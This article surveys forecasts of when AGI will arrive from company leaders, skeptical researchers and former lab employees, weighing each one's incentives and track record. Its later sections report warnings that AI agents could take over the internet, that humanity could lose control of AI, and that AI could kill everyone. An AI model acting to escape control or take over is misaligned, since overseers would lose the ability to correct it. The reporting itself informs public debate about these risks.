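Fortune's headline about Suleyman's forecast gave AI "18 months—for all white-collar work to be automated by AI", but he had said most tasks, not all work. The difference matters a lot to white-collar workers, because if AI did 80% of an accountant's tasks, the accountant might spend the whole week on the other 20%. Even so, Suleyman's forecast is earlier than that of Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, although Kaplan was predicting only what AI could do. Suleyman was predicting what it would actually take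 over, which also depends on how quickly employers change.

Nadella, Suleyman's boss, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that a company declaring its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the benchmark instead. If people were going to compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, he said, there should be growth to match, and he suggested 5% after inflation for developed countries.

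The world economy usually grows at a little over 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 10%, it would double in just over seven. No country at the frontier of technology has ever sustained growth that fast, so Nadella's benchmark is extremely high. He didn't say when he expected AI to meet it.

His test has a great advantage over OpenAI's practice of relying on its president's statements about what era we are in, because national statistics offices do the measuring. But it is a better test of whether AI matters to most people than of whether AGI exists, because it would be slow to detect AGI and might never do so. Companies took decades to reorganize their factories around electric motors, and a laboratory could have a system that met every definition of AGI in use while growth stayed at 3%. A company might also keep the system to itself for safety reasons, as OpenAI now says it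 may. Regulation, limited energy or a shortage of things that people want to buy could hold growth down permanently.

AI is not close to passing, based on the available figures. Marcus quotes Bloomberg's description of the San Francisco Fed's August 2026 estimates of American total-factor productivity as "not pretty". Total-factor productivity is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. The estimates cover an earlier period, so they are weak evidence about models released that autumn.

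Nadella's test can help check Suleyman's forecast. If AI fully automates most computer-based tasks by August 2027, much of the workforce in rich countries will be able to produce far more, and growth should pick up noticeably by 2028 or 2029. If growth doesn't pick up, either Suleyman was wrong or the automated tasks weren't worth very much.

Nadella's and Suleyman's views both suit Microsoft's position. When Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI, Microsoft could still have lost rights under its contract with OpenAI if OpenAI declared AGI. Suleyman's forecasts became bolder after the companies revised the contract in October 2025 and left Microsoft free to pursue AGI on its own. But Microsoft also sells AI to businesses and owns a large stake in OpenAI, which gains value when investors believe AGI is near. If Nadella had only wanted to help the share price, he probably would not have chosen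 a test for AGI that Microsoft's products are so far from passing.

### Chinese lab leaders and the chip shortage

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023, rarely gives interviews, but in July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that AGI might take two, five or ten years (July 2026, 2029 or 2034) but would come within our lifetimes. He gave no odds, and the range is so wide that it mainly shows he takes the goal seriously.

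He said DeepSeek had no agreed roadmap to AGI but was betting on mathematics and code, on models that handle more than text, and on language itself. He thought mathematics and code were a natural testing ground for AGI because, like Go, they are closed systems in which a computer can check the answer. Two years later, AI was advancing fastest in mathematics and code, and Greenblatt was revising his forecast because of it.

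Liang also said that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips, and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese companies were about half as efficient as the best foreign ones at designing and training models, and also half as efficient in their use of data. They would therefore need four times the compute for the same result, while they could legally buy less of it.

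Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, gave a longer timeline at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. He said AI could start to take people's jobs within five to ten years and might take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. Taking over all remaining human work is roughly what some people mean by AGI. His timeline puts that between 2035 and 2045, much later than any forecast by an American company's leader.

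Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has laid out the most detailed path to superintelligence of any Chinese leader. He had told investors in February 2025 that AGI was Alibaba's primary goal. At the company's cloud conference that September he called AGI, which he defined as AI with general human-level cognition, a certainty and only the beginning. He described three stages:

1. AI learns from the written record of human knowledge and acquires general abilities such as conversation and reasoning.
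2. AI acts on its own, using tools to help people with real tasks. Wu thought the industry was at this stage.
3. AI improves itself and surpasses humans. To do this it has to collect its own data from the physical world, instead of relying on what people have written down, and learn from it continuously.

Wu put no date on the third stage, but he said that by 2032 Alibaba Cloud's data centers would use ten times as much energy as in 2022, to prepare for superintelligence. That is growth of about 26% a year, which is a lot for a power grid but modest compared with the tenfold jumps Musk talks about. It is compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2032, in 2040 or never, since a cloud company could sell that much computing to ordinary customers.

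The other companies' leaders have mostly avoided dates. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), came closest to giving one in autumn 2025, when he told reporters that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would probably still fall well short in others. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in a 2024 interview that he cared about how AI would change the world over the next ten to twenty years, which is a planning period rather than a forecast. At Tencent's 2023 shareholder meeting, founder Pony Ma compared AI to the invention of electricity and said that over such a long period, bringing out the light bulb a month earlier hardly matters.

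Tencent's limited supply of AI chips may partly explain Ma's patience. In November 2025 the company told investors that its capital spending for the year would be lower than planned because of chip supply. Two months later, at a meeting of Chinese AI leaders in Beijing, the discussion was more about whether a Chinese company could lead the field in three to five years than about when AGI would arrive. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20% or less. He said OpenAI could devote enormous amounts of compute to research on its next generation of models, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful, but one of his conditions was that China learn to make its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips.

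Wu's forecast fits his company's position best. He predicted in the same speech that the world would end up with only five or six giant cloud platforms, and Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, plainly intends to be one of them. If the path to superintelligence needs ten times the energy, Alibaba can also sell a great deal of computing along the way. The clearest counterexample to reading these statements as salesmanship is Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder. Two days after Zhipu's shares started trading in Hong Kong, he told the Beijing meeting that although some people thought Chinese models had overtaken American ones, the gap might actually be widening.

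## Insiders who expect AGI to take longer

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and ran Tesla's AI work from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Anthropic's official forecast at the time was still powerful AI by early 2027. A month later, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a range of five to twenty years. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta after 12 years, had long argued that making language models larger would not lead to human-level AI.

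| Person | Date of statement | Forecast | Calendar dates | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | October 2024 | several years, if not a decade | by about 2034, or much later | AMI Labs, his own start-up |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | about a decade | around 2035 | Anthropic, since May 2026 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | five to twenty years | November 2030 to November 2045 | Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he co-founded |

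Current employees who publicly say AGI will take longer are harder to find. One is DeepSeek's Chen Deli, who gives a range of ten to twenty years. Microsoft's Satya Nadella is more skeptical of AGI as a milestone than of when it is predicted to arrive.

### Three forecasts of three things

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy said "decade of agents" was more accurate than "year of agents", a phrase used in the industry. His standard is an agent that a manager would choose to hire as an employee or intern. When Patel asked why that would take ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching people make predictions. He said the problems seemed solvable but hard, and that on average "it just feels like a decade to me". Fortune (2025) reported this as "at least a decade", which is a stronger claim.

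He had made one of the early mistakes himself. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse for Universe, a project the company released in December 2016. The agent pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Agents of this kind started to work only after developers built them on language models, most of a decade later.

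Sutskever's forecast is for a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he argued that the term AGI sets the wrong target because people don't meet it either. They lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn on the job instead. He imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but could become a programmer or a doctor. His range is compatible with the ten years given in the OpenAI post he co-signed in 2023.

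LeCun's estimate is close to Sam Altman's. In a post on X in October 2024, LeCun calculated that Altman's "few thousand days" meant roughly six to nine years and concluded that they didn't disagree, though he thought it could take much longer. They disagree mainly about whether language models are the way to reach AGI.

All of these forecasts would have seemed short ten years ago. In 2015 even Altman expected AGI to take decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. Some people still expect AGI to take decades, including Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's first deep learning team. He said in 2025 that AI able to do any intellectual task was "decades away or longer", according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

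### Learning on the job

A language model learns only during training, when it processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and its developers' software adjusts its internal parameters. After that the parameters stay fixed. Anything a user tells the model goes into its context window, the text available to it while it works, and is gone when the session ends.

Karpathy compares a model's parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its context window to working memory. Patel said that a version of Meta's Llama 3 stored about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text, while its working memory grew by about 320 kilobytes, roughly 35 million times as much, for each token it read in use. Karpathy thinks people turn working memory into long-term memory during sleep, and that models have no equivalent. Patel suggested that models might develop this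 ability by themselves if developers trained them across many sessions and rewarded them for remembering, but Karpathy wasn't convinced.

To refute the argument, a model would have to do a job clearly better in its third month than in its first, without engineers retraining it. No frontier developer has shown a model doing this. But the gap may matter less than Karpathy thought. Models can compensate for much of it by writing notes to themselves, as Greg Brockman argued, and a project as long as METR's 27-hour tasks usually involves learning a good deal during the work. Patel had done more than most to promote continual learning as a requirement for AGI, but according to Mowshowitz, by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030.

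### Ten thousand hours of practice

Sutskever thinks the main problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He says models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He thinks this may explain why a model can ace a difficult test but struggle to fix a bug. It can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user asks it to fix the second.

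Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people a head start in vision and movement. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, an example he credits to LeCun, but with eyes that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. He argues that mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so if people learn those quickly too, they probably have a better way of learning than AI models do.

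Karpathy described a flaw in how models learn now. In reinforcement learning, a model might make a hundred attempts at a math problem, three of which reach the right answer. Training then reinforces every step of those three attempts, including any wrong turns. A long piece of work yields only one fact, whether the final answer was right, which Karpathy called "sucking supervision through a straw". Sutskever expects developers to improve on this with value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

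The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the more pessimistic versions of these arguments. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. In November, an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Todd had put the chance of anything like this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

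No model could have memorized those proofs, because they didn't exist. This is a particular problem for Karpathy's argument, since he told Patel that models were "not very good at code that has never been written before" and agreed that this was why his timelines were longer. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot from scratch. He had deliberately replaced a standard component with his own, and the models kept trying to put the standard one back.

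AI research involves a lot of code that nobody has written before, and models have become much more useful for writing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. That figure measures quantity, and models tend to write too much code, but METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest that models have become more useful.

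Sutskever can explain the proofs more easily, because his first student would be very good at mathematics, where there are plenty of problems to practice on and a computer can check the answers. Strong evidence against his view would be a model becoming expert in a field with few examples and no quick way to grade them. The 2026 evidence from such fields mostly supports him, including METR's test of AI-designed evaluations and Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work.

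Discussing the METR study in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research at Anthropic is evidence that AI can automate AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt that automating AI research would then lead to AI that beats experts at everything, because data in many fields will still be slow to collect. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that makes training environments for AI, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

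Sutskever also predicted more broadly that what companies are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out". A year later, there is no sign of it petering out. Soon after the interview, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The clarified claim is more cautious but harder to test, because he won't say publicly what he thinks is missing.

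### Errors that add up

LeCun has used a simple formula in his talks to argue that language models can't be reliable over long stretches of work. If a model makes a fatal mistake with probability $e$ at each step, the chance that it is still on track after $n$ steps is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

A model with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries.

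The formula assumes that the error rate is fixed and that the model can't recover from a mistake. If either assumption is wrong, models should be able to do longer and longer tasks, which is what has happened. The best model had a time horizon of about five hours when Cotra made her predictions in January 2026, and 27 hours by November. If fatal mistakes come at a steady rate per hour of human work, and METR's old and new tasks are comparable, that rate fell by more than 80%. Models now also run tests and fix what fails, so many of their mistakes aren't fatal.

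LeCun is still partly right under the same assumption of a steady error rate. A model that completes half of 27-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about nine hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. An employer who can easily check the work may not mind, but for running a hospital's drug orders, the 99% figure matters most. At Tesla, Karpathy found that each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before.

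Google researchers measured consistency in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy, developed from ones that at least one model had gotten wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model was right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of it. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right about 86% of the time. The questions are short, so the inconsistency is not limited to long tasks, which give a model more chances to fail.

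### Four years of looking around

LeCun's deeper objection is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. By watching the world, a child learns that objects fall and that people can't walk through walls. LeCun wants AI to learn a "world model" in a similar way, mainly from video. Such a model predicts the general outcome of an AI's actions rather than every pixel.

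LeCun's count partly conflicts with Sutskever's claim that children need only a tiny fraction of a model's data. Sutskever remembers being able to recognize cars well at five, after spending most of his time at home. By LeCun's count, a child that age has seen more data than a model, though much of what Sutskever saw was the same few rooms. Better data might fix much of the problem if LeCun is right, but if Sutskever is right, developers need a better way for models to learn from whatever data they have.

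A robot trained mostly on text that could cook competently in a stranger's kitchen would be strong evidence against LeCun's view, but nobody has one. Erdil expects that next year AI will be able to control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would be a step in that direction. In the Google exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with it than with text. This result would be expected if LeCun were right, but also if the models were just bad at perceiving images.

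Whether any of this delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined. An AI settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, without any physical experience of fluids. Karpathy suspects that AI can skip some brain functions, such as those of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. But even a definition limited to office work would include reading charts and screens.

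### Who has changed their mind

Karpathy changed his mind about agents within about two months. In October 2025 he said they "just don't work". In November he was writing about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents were writing 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called the switch the biggest change to how he programs in roughly two decades. He still complained that the models made wrong assumptions without checking them, didn't ask when they were confused, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

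In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the first and largest stage of a model's training. 杨 (2026), in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*, reports that Karpathy planned to build a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, and that in July he denied a rumor that he had left. He had said models were bad at the kind of work he is now using them for, and gave that as one reason for his longer timeline. He doesn't seem to have given a new date for AGI, but he would need a new reason to keep saying 2035.

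Sutskever doesn't appear to have revised his range, and a year without a stall is only modest evidence against it, since the range doesn't begin until November 2030. LeCun left Meta to build world models at AMI Labs, so he is now more committed to his view. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, takes the opposite view from both. He said in 2025 that he expected no fundamentally new trends by 2035 beyond transformers, pretraining, reasoning and models that handle more than text. All of these people have worked inside the leading labs and they still disagree, so what they saw there can't have settled the question.

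### Companies built on doubt

Karpathy suggested to Patel that companies might be exaggerating what agents could do because they were "trying to fundraise or something like that". The same suspicion can apply to the skeptics. SSI has raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. If AGI mainly takes more compute, SSI has little chance of getting there first. Its investors need scaling to fall short and the missing idea to be found before their money runs out, so a forecast of five to twenty years suits them. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026 on a similar argument.

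Both founders may still be sincere, since people also start companies because of what they already believe. LeCun criticized language models for years while Meta, his employer, was spending billions of dollars on them, which probably hurt his standing there. Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI when the startup was raising money at a $32 billion valuation.

Karpathy had the least at stake when he made his forecast. He was running Eureka Labs, a small education company that didn't depend on AGI being far away. He now works for Anthropic. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the company was worth nearly $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. A shorter forecast from him today would therefore deserve more suspicion than the long one did. This concern applies less to his change of mind about agents, which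 he announced months before he took the job.

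## Former employees and whistleblowers

Daniel Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. When he resigned in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Refusing "meant giving up millions of dollars in equity", according to the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. A few weeks later, after press reports about these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. Two months before he resigned, he wrote that he expected to need money within about three years, because he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then.

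A former employee who has given up money to speak seems more credible than a chief executive who is raising money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, William Saunders and Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and then said how soon AGI might come. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, drew far more attention than any of them. He has warned about the coming months but has not given a date for AGI.

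### Kokotajlo's moving median

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario. His colleague Eli Lifland traced Kokotajlo's forecasts back to 2018 in the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last three rows below come from later updates and from Kokotajlo's Senate testimony.

| Date of statement | Median date | Thing predicted |
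|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | human-level machine intelligence |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | human-level machine intelligence |
| November 2020 | 2030 | the "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | AGI |
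| August 2026 | slightly earlier than in April | AGI, if nobody slows down |
| September 2026 | end of 2028 | automation of AI research |

He defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar than Legg's minimal AGI. The first two medians are rough because Lifland inferred them from the odds Kokotajlo gave for 2040 (30%, then 40%).

The largest change came in 2020, before he worked at OpenAI, when his median fell by about 20 years. Part of that drop may reflect a change of question, since a point of no return could come before AGI. He wrote that his median was already 2029 when he joined OpenAI in early 2022, and that things had then gone mostly as he expected. Lifland writes that he joined late that year and that his median dropped to 2027. On either account, his time at OpenAI can explain a drop of at most two years.

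After leaving, he moved the date later. In February 2025 he said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work, though he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining had shaped his intuitions. *AI 2027* came out two months later, when his median was 2028. The year in the title was his mode, the year he thought most likely. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that he had delayed his forecast, but they compared the old mode with a newer median or a model's output, which made the delay look longer than it was. His median had in fact moved by about two and a half years in nine months.

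Kokotajlo then moved his forecast earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, he and his colleagues forecast when AI companies would have an "automated coder". They define this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

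By August the group had a method that relies less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, $U$, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that $U-1$ grows exponentially. If it doubles every $D$ months, the wait for an automated coder is

$$D \times \log_2\frac{U_{\text{coder}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}$$

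Kokotajlo's own estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028.

In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at about 4. Their answers over time imply a doubling time of about three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. With those numbers, the same formula gives a date just over nine months after the survey, in early 2027. Kokotajlo thinks the employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. His forecast differs from the one implied by their answers by about 16 months, entirely because of how much he trusts people's estimates of their own speed.

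On September 30, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he "would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028". In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), this refers to companies automating all of AI research, including the parts that aren't coding, and is not his median for AGI. It fits his August numbers well, since it allows seven months after May 2028 for the rest of the research. Some of his *AI 2027* co-authors have since become more confident than he was in September, and now lean towards 2027 if nobody slows down.

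Kokotajlo has a better record than most forecasters. His 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* described the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right. His errors included predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen and expecting AI to beat people at the game Diplomacy three years later than it did. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

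### The letter of June 2024

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME's headline, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, was blunter than anything in the letter (Burga, 2024). Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name. Six others signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

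They wrote that AI companies hold substantial private information about what their systems can and can't do, how good their protective measures are, and how likely different kinds of harm are. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

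The signatories asked the companies to commit to four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation for it, including by taking away vested equity
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- a culture in which current and former employees can criticize openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

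The letter doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive, but it helps explain why former employees' forecasts are so hard to check. People who have left can freely publish a median date, but the internal test results that might justify it usually stay confidential.

### Aschenbrenner's essay, two years on

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI that is smarter than people until the company fired him in April 2024 and accused him of leaking. He says that he shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that a memo he sent the board about weak security contributed to his dismissal.

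That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He argued that it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which was his definition of AGI. He based this on the growth of effective compute, the computing power behind a model adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He estimated that computing power was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were worth about another threefold, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. In four years, growth like this had taken OpenAI from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high school student. He expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, with further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use a computer and work for longer.

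The growth rates were well supported, but most of the argument for a date depends on the comparison with schoolchildren. If GPT-4 was like a high school student, one more jump would produce something like a researcher. But GPT-4 was better than most adults at some things and worse than a child at others, so it's hard to place it on that scale.

A scorecard compiled in mid-2026 covers eight of his main predictions.

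| Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | on track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | on track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | on track, and ahead of his figures |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead | wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | open |
| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | open |
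| AI research speeds itself up explosively between 2027 and 2029 | too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive military advantage in the 2030s | too early |

The first grade is generous. It relies on high benchmark scores, and models later fell short in Epoch AI's trial on real work. The second grade is better supported, because Nathan Delisle had checked the growth rates separately in 2025 and found them roughly right, though individual models were up to about three times above or below the trend. Jamie Harris, who evaluated the essays in March 2026, found that AI revenue was $60 billion a year on the most generous count, well below the roughly $100 billion in Aschenbrenner's sketch. Harris also thought that models had reached the predicted scores without causing the shock Aschenbrenner expected.

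Aschenbrenner was clearly wrong about open models, which anyone can download and run. He thought they would fall behind as American companies kept their best algorithms secret. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, were three to six months behind the leaders and much cheaper. He wanted the companies to guard their secrets like weapons because he expected secrecy to give the US a durable lead. The very best models are still closed, but their lead of a few months isn't durable.

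This failed prediction doesn't make AGI by 2027 any less likely, since good open models don't slow down the closed ones. It is better evidence about the value of his inside knowledge. His predictions about computing power, algorithms and investment did well, but he could have made them by extending trends in public data. He misjudged how much the companies' secrets were worth, a question on which a former OpenAI researcher should have had an advantage over outsiders.

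The AGI prediction has a little over a year left, if "by 2027" includes all of 2027. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would miss that deadline by about three months, while the latest forecast from Kokotajlo's co-authors would meet it. The prediction now seems to have close to even odds, which few people would have given it when it was published.

Aschenbrenner has since started an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, which backs companies he expects to profit from the AI boom. By the summer of 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal. He therefore gains when other investors share his views and loses if he is wrong about the boom. The fund's returns are a poor test of his 2027 date for AGI, however, because investments in chips and power stations can be profitable even if AGI does not arrive in 2027 or at all.

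### Saunders and Brundage

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI and left in February 2024. That September he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that it was plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, or by September 2027, though he said significant gaps remained. By saying "plausible" and "as little as", he committed himself to little more than taking that date seriously.

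His evidence was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company had announced five days before the hearing. He pointed to its results on problems from an international programming competition he had spent years training for in high school. Anyone who had read OpenAI's announcement could have made the same argument. The testimony only an insider could have given was about OpenAI's security, which has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

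Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness until October 2024. When he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He wanted more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish. Soon afterwards he said that within a few years AI would be able to do basically anything a person can do remotely on a computer.

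Brundage also accepted a bet with Gary Marcus, which Musk wouldn't do. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Several resemble the ones Marcus had offered Musk, but three are far harder: Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. He may have been less confident than that, because people aren't always as careful with charity bets as with their own money, and he may have wanted publicity for his argument. He can still win if AI fails two tasks, so he needs it to do at least one of the three hard ones, and this year's mathematical proofs give him at least an arguable case for the discoveries.

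### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who is 27, worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and posted his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The headline of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) says he spent three years at Anthropic, but that was his total at both companies. He told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), repeats a report that Coxon joined only in July.

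Within five days, two other people at Anthropic had made similar warnings, and headlines have tended to run them together.

| Date | Speaker | Warning | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 8 | Coxon | the people building AI believe it could kill everyone | by the end of the decade |
| September 9 | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | a chance of over 10% that AI kills everyone | by September 2036 |
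| September 12 | Dario Amodei | a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 |
| September 13 | Coxon | AI's capabilities will be "quite scary" | March to September 2027 |

Hubinger began his reply to Coxon with "Jacob is correct here" and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His figure was for "within the next decade", but the summary at the top of paddo's post has "this decade", which would end the period about six years earlier. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low, a caveat that most headlines left out, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

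Both warnings about 2027 appear in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026). Amodei's is more specific, and he estimated the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Coxon's is nearly unfalsifiable, since many people already found AI's capabilities scary. According to State of AI, he had earlier told The Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. That claim is easier to check, though he didn't say how likely those scenarios were.

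Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. According to paddo, it told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. On September 13, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They disagree about what to do, as Coxon had written that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei's September 12 essay proposed a slower pace without halting training.

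Unlike most whistleblowers, Coxon didn't disclose any wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he expected competitive pressure to lead there. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported that he also acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Most usefully, he wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express their fear in private. If he is right, the leaders are not exaggerating their worries to advertise their products. Colleagues who still had jobs to lose quickly agreed with him, which supports his claim but doesn't show whether the fears are justified.

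On October 5 he told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Fortune's headline for *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) puts this next to a line about safety fixes being "duct tape that will fall off later". That line came from Kokotajlo, who had used the same image in the Senate five days earlier.

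### What leaving changes

Former employees have less financial incentive than current ones to raise an AI company's value, but they still have some. Coxon quit two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns OpenAI shares, which would be worth more if investors concluded that AI was about to become enormously powerful. However, he is arguing for governments to temporarily ban further progress, which would make those shares worth less.

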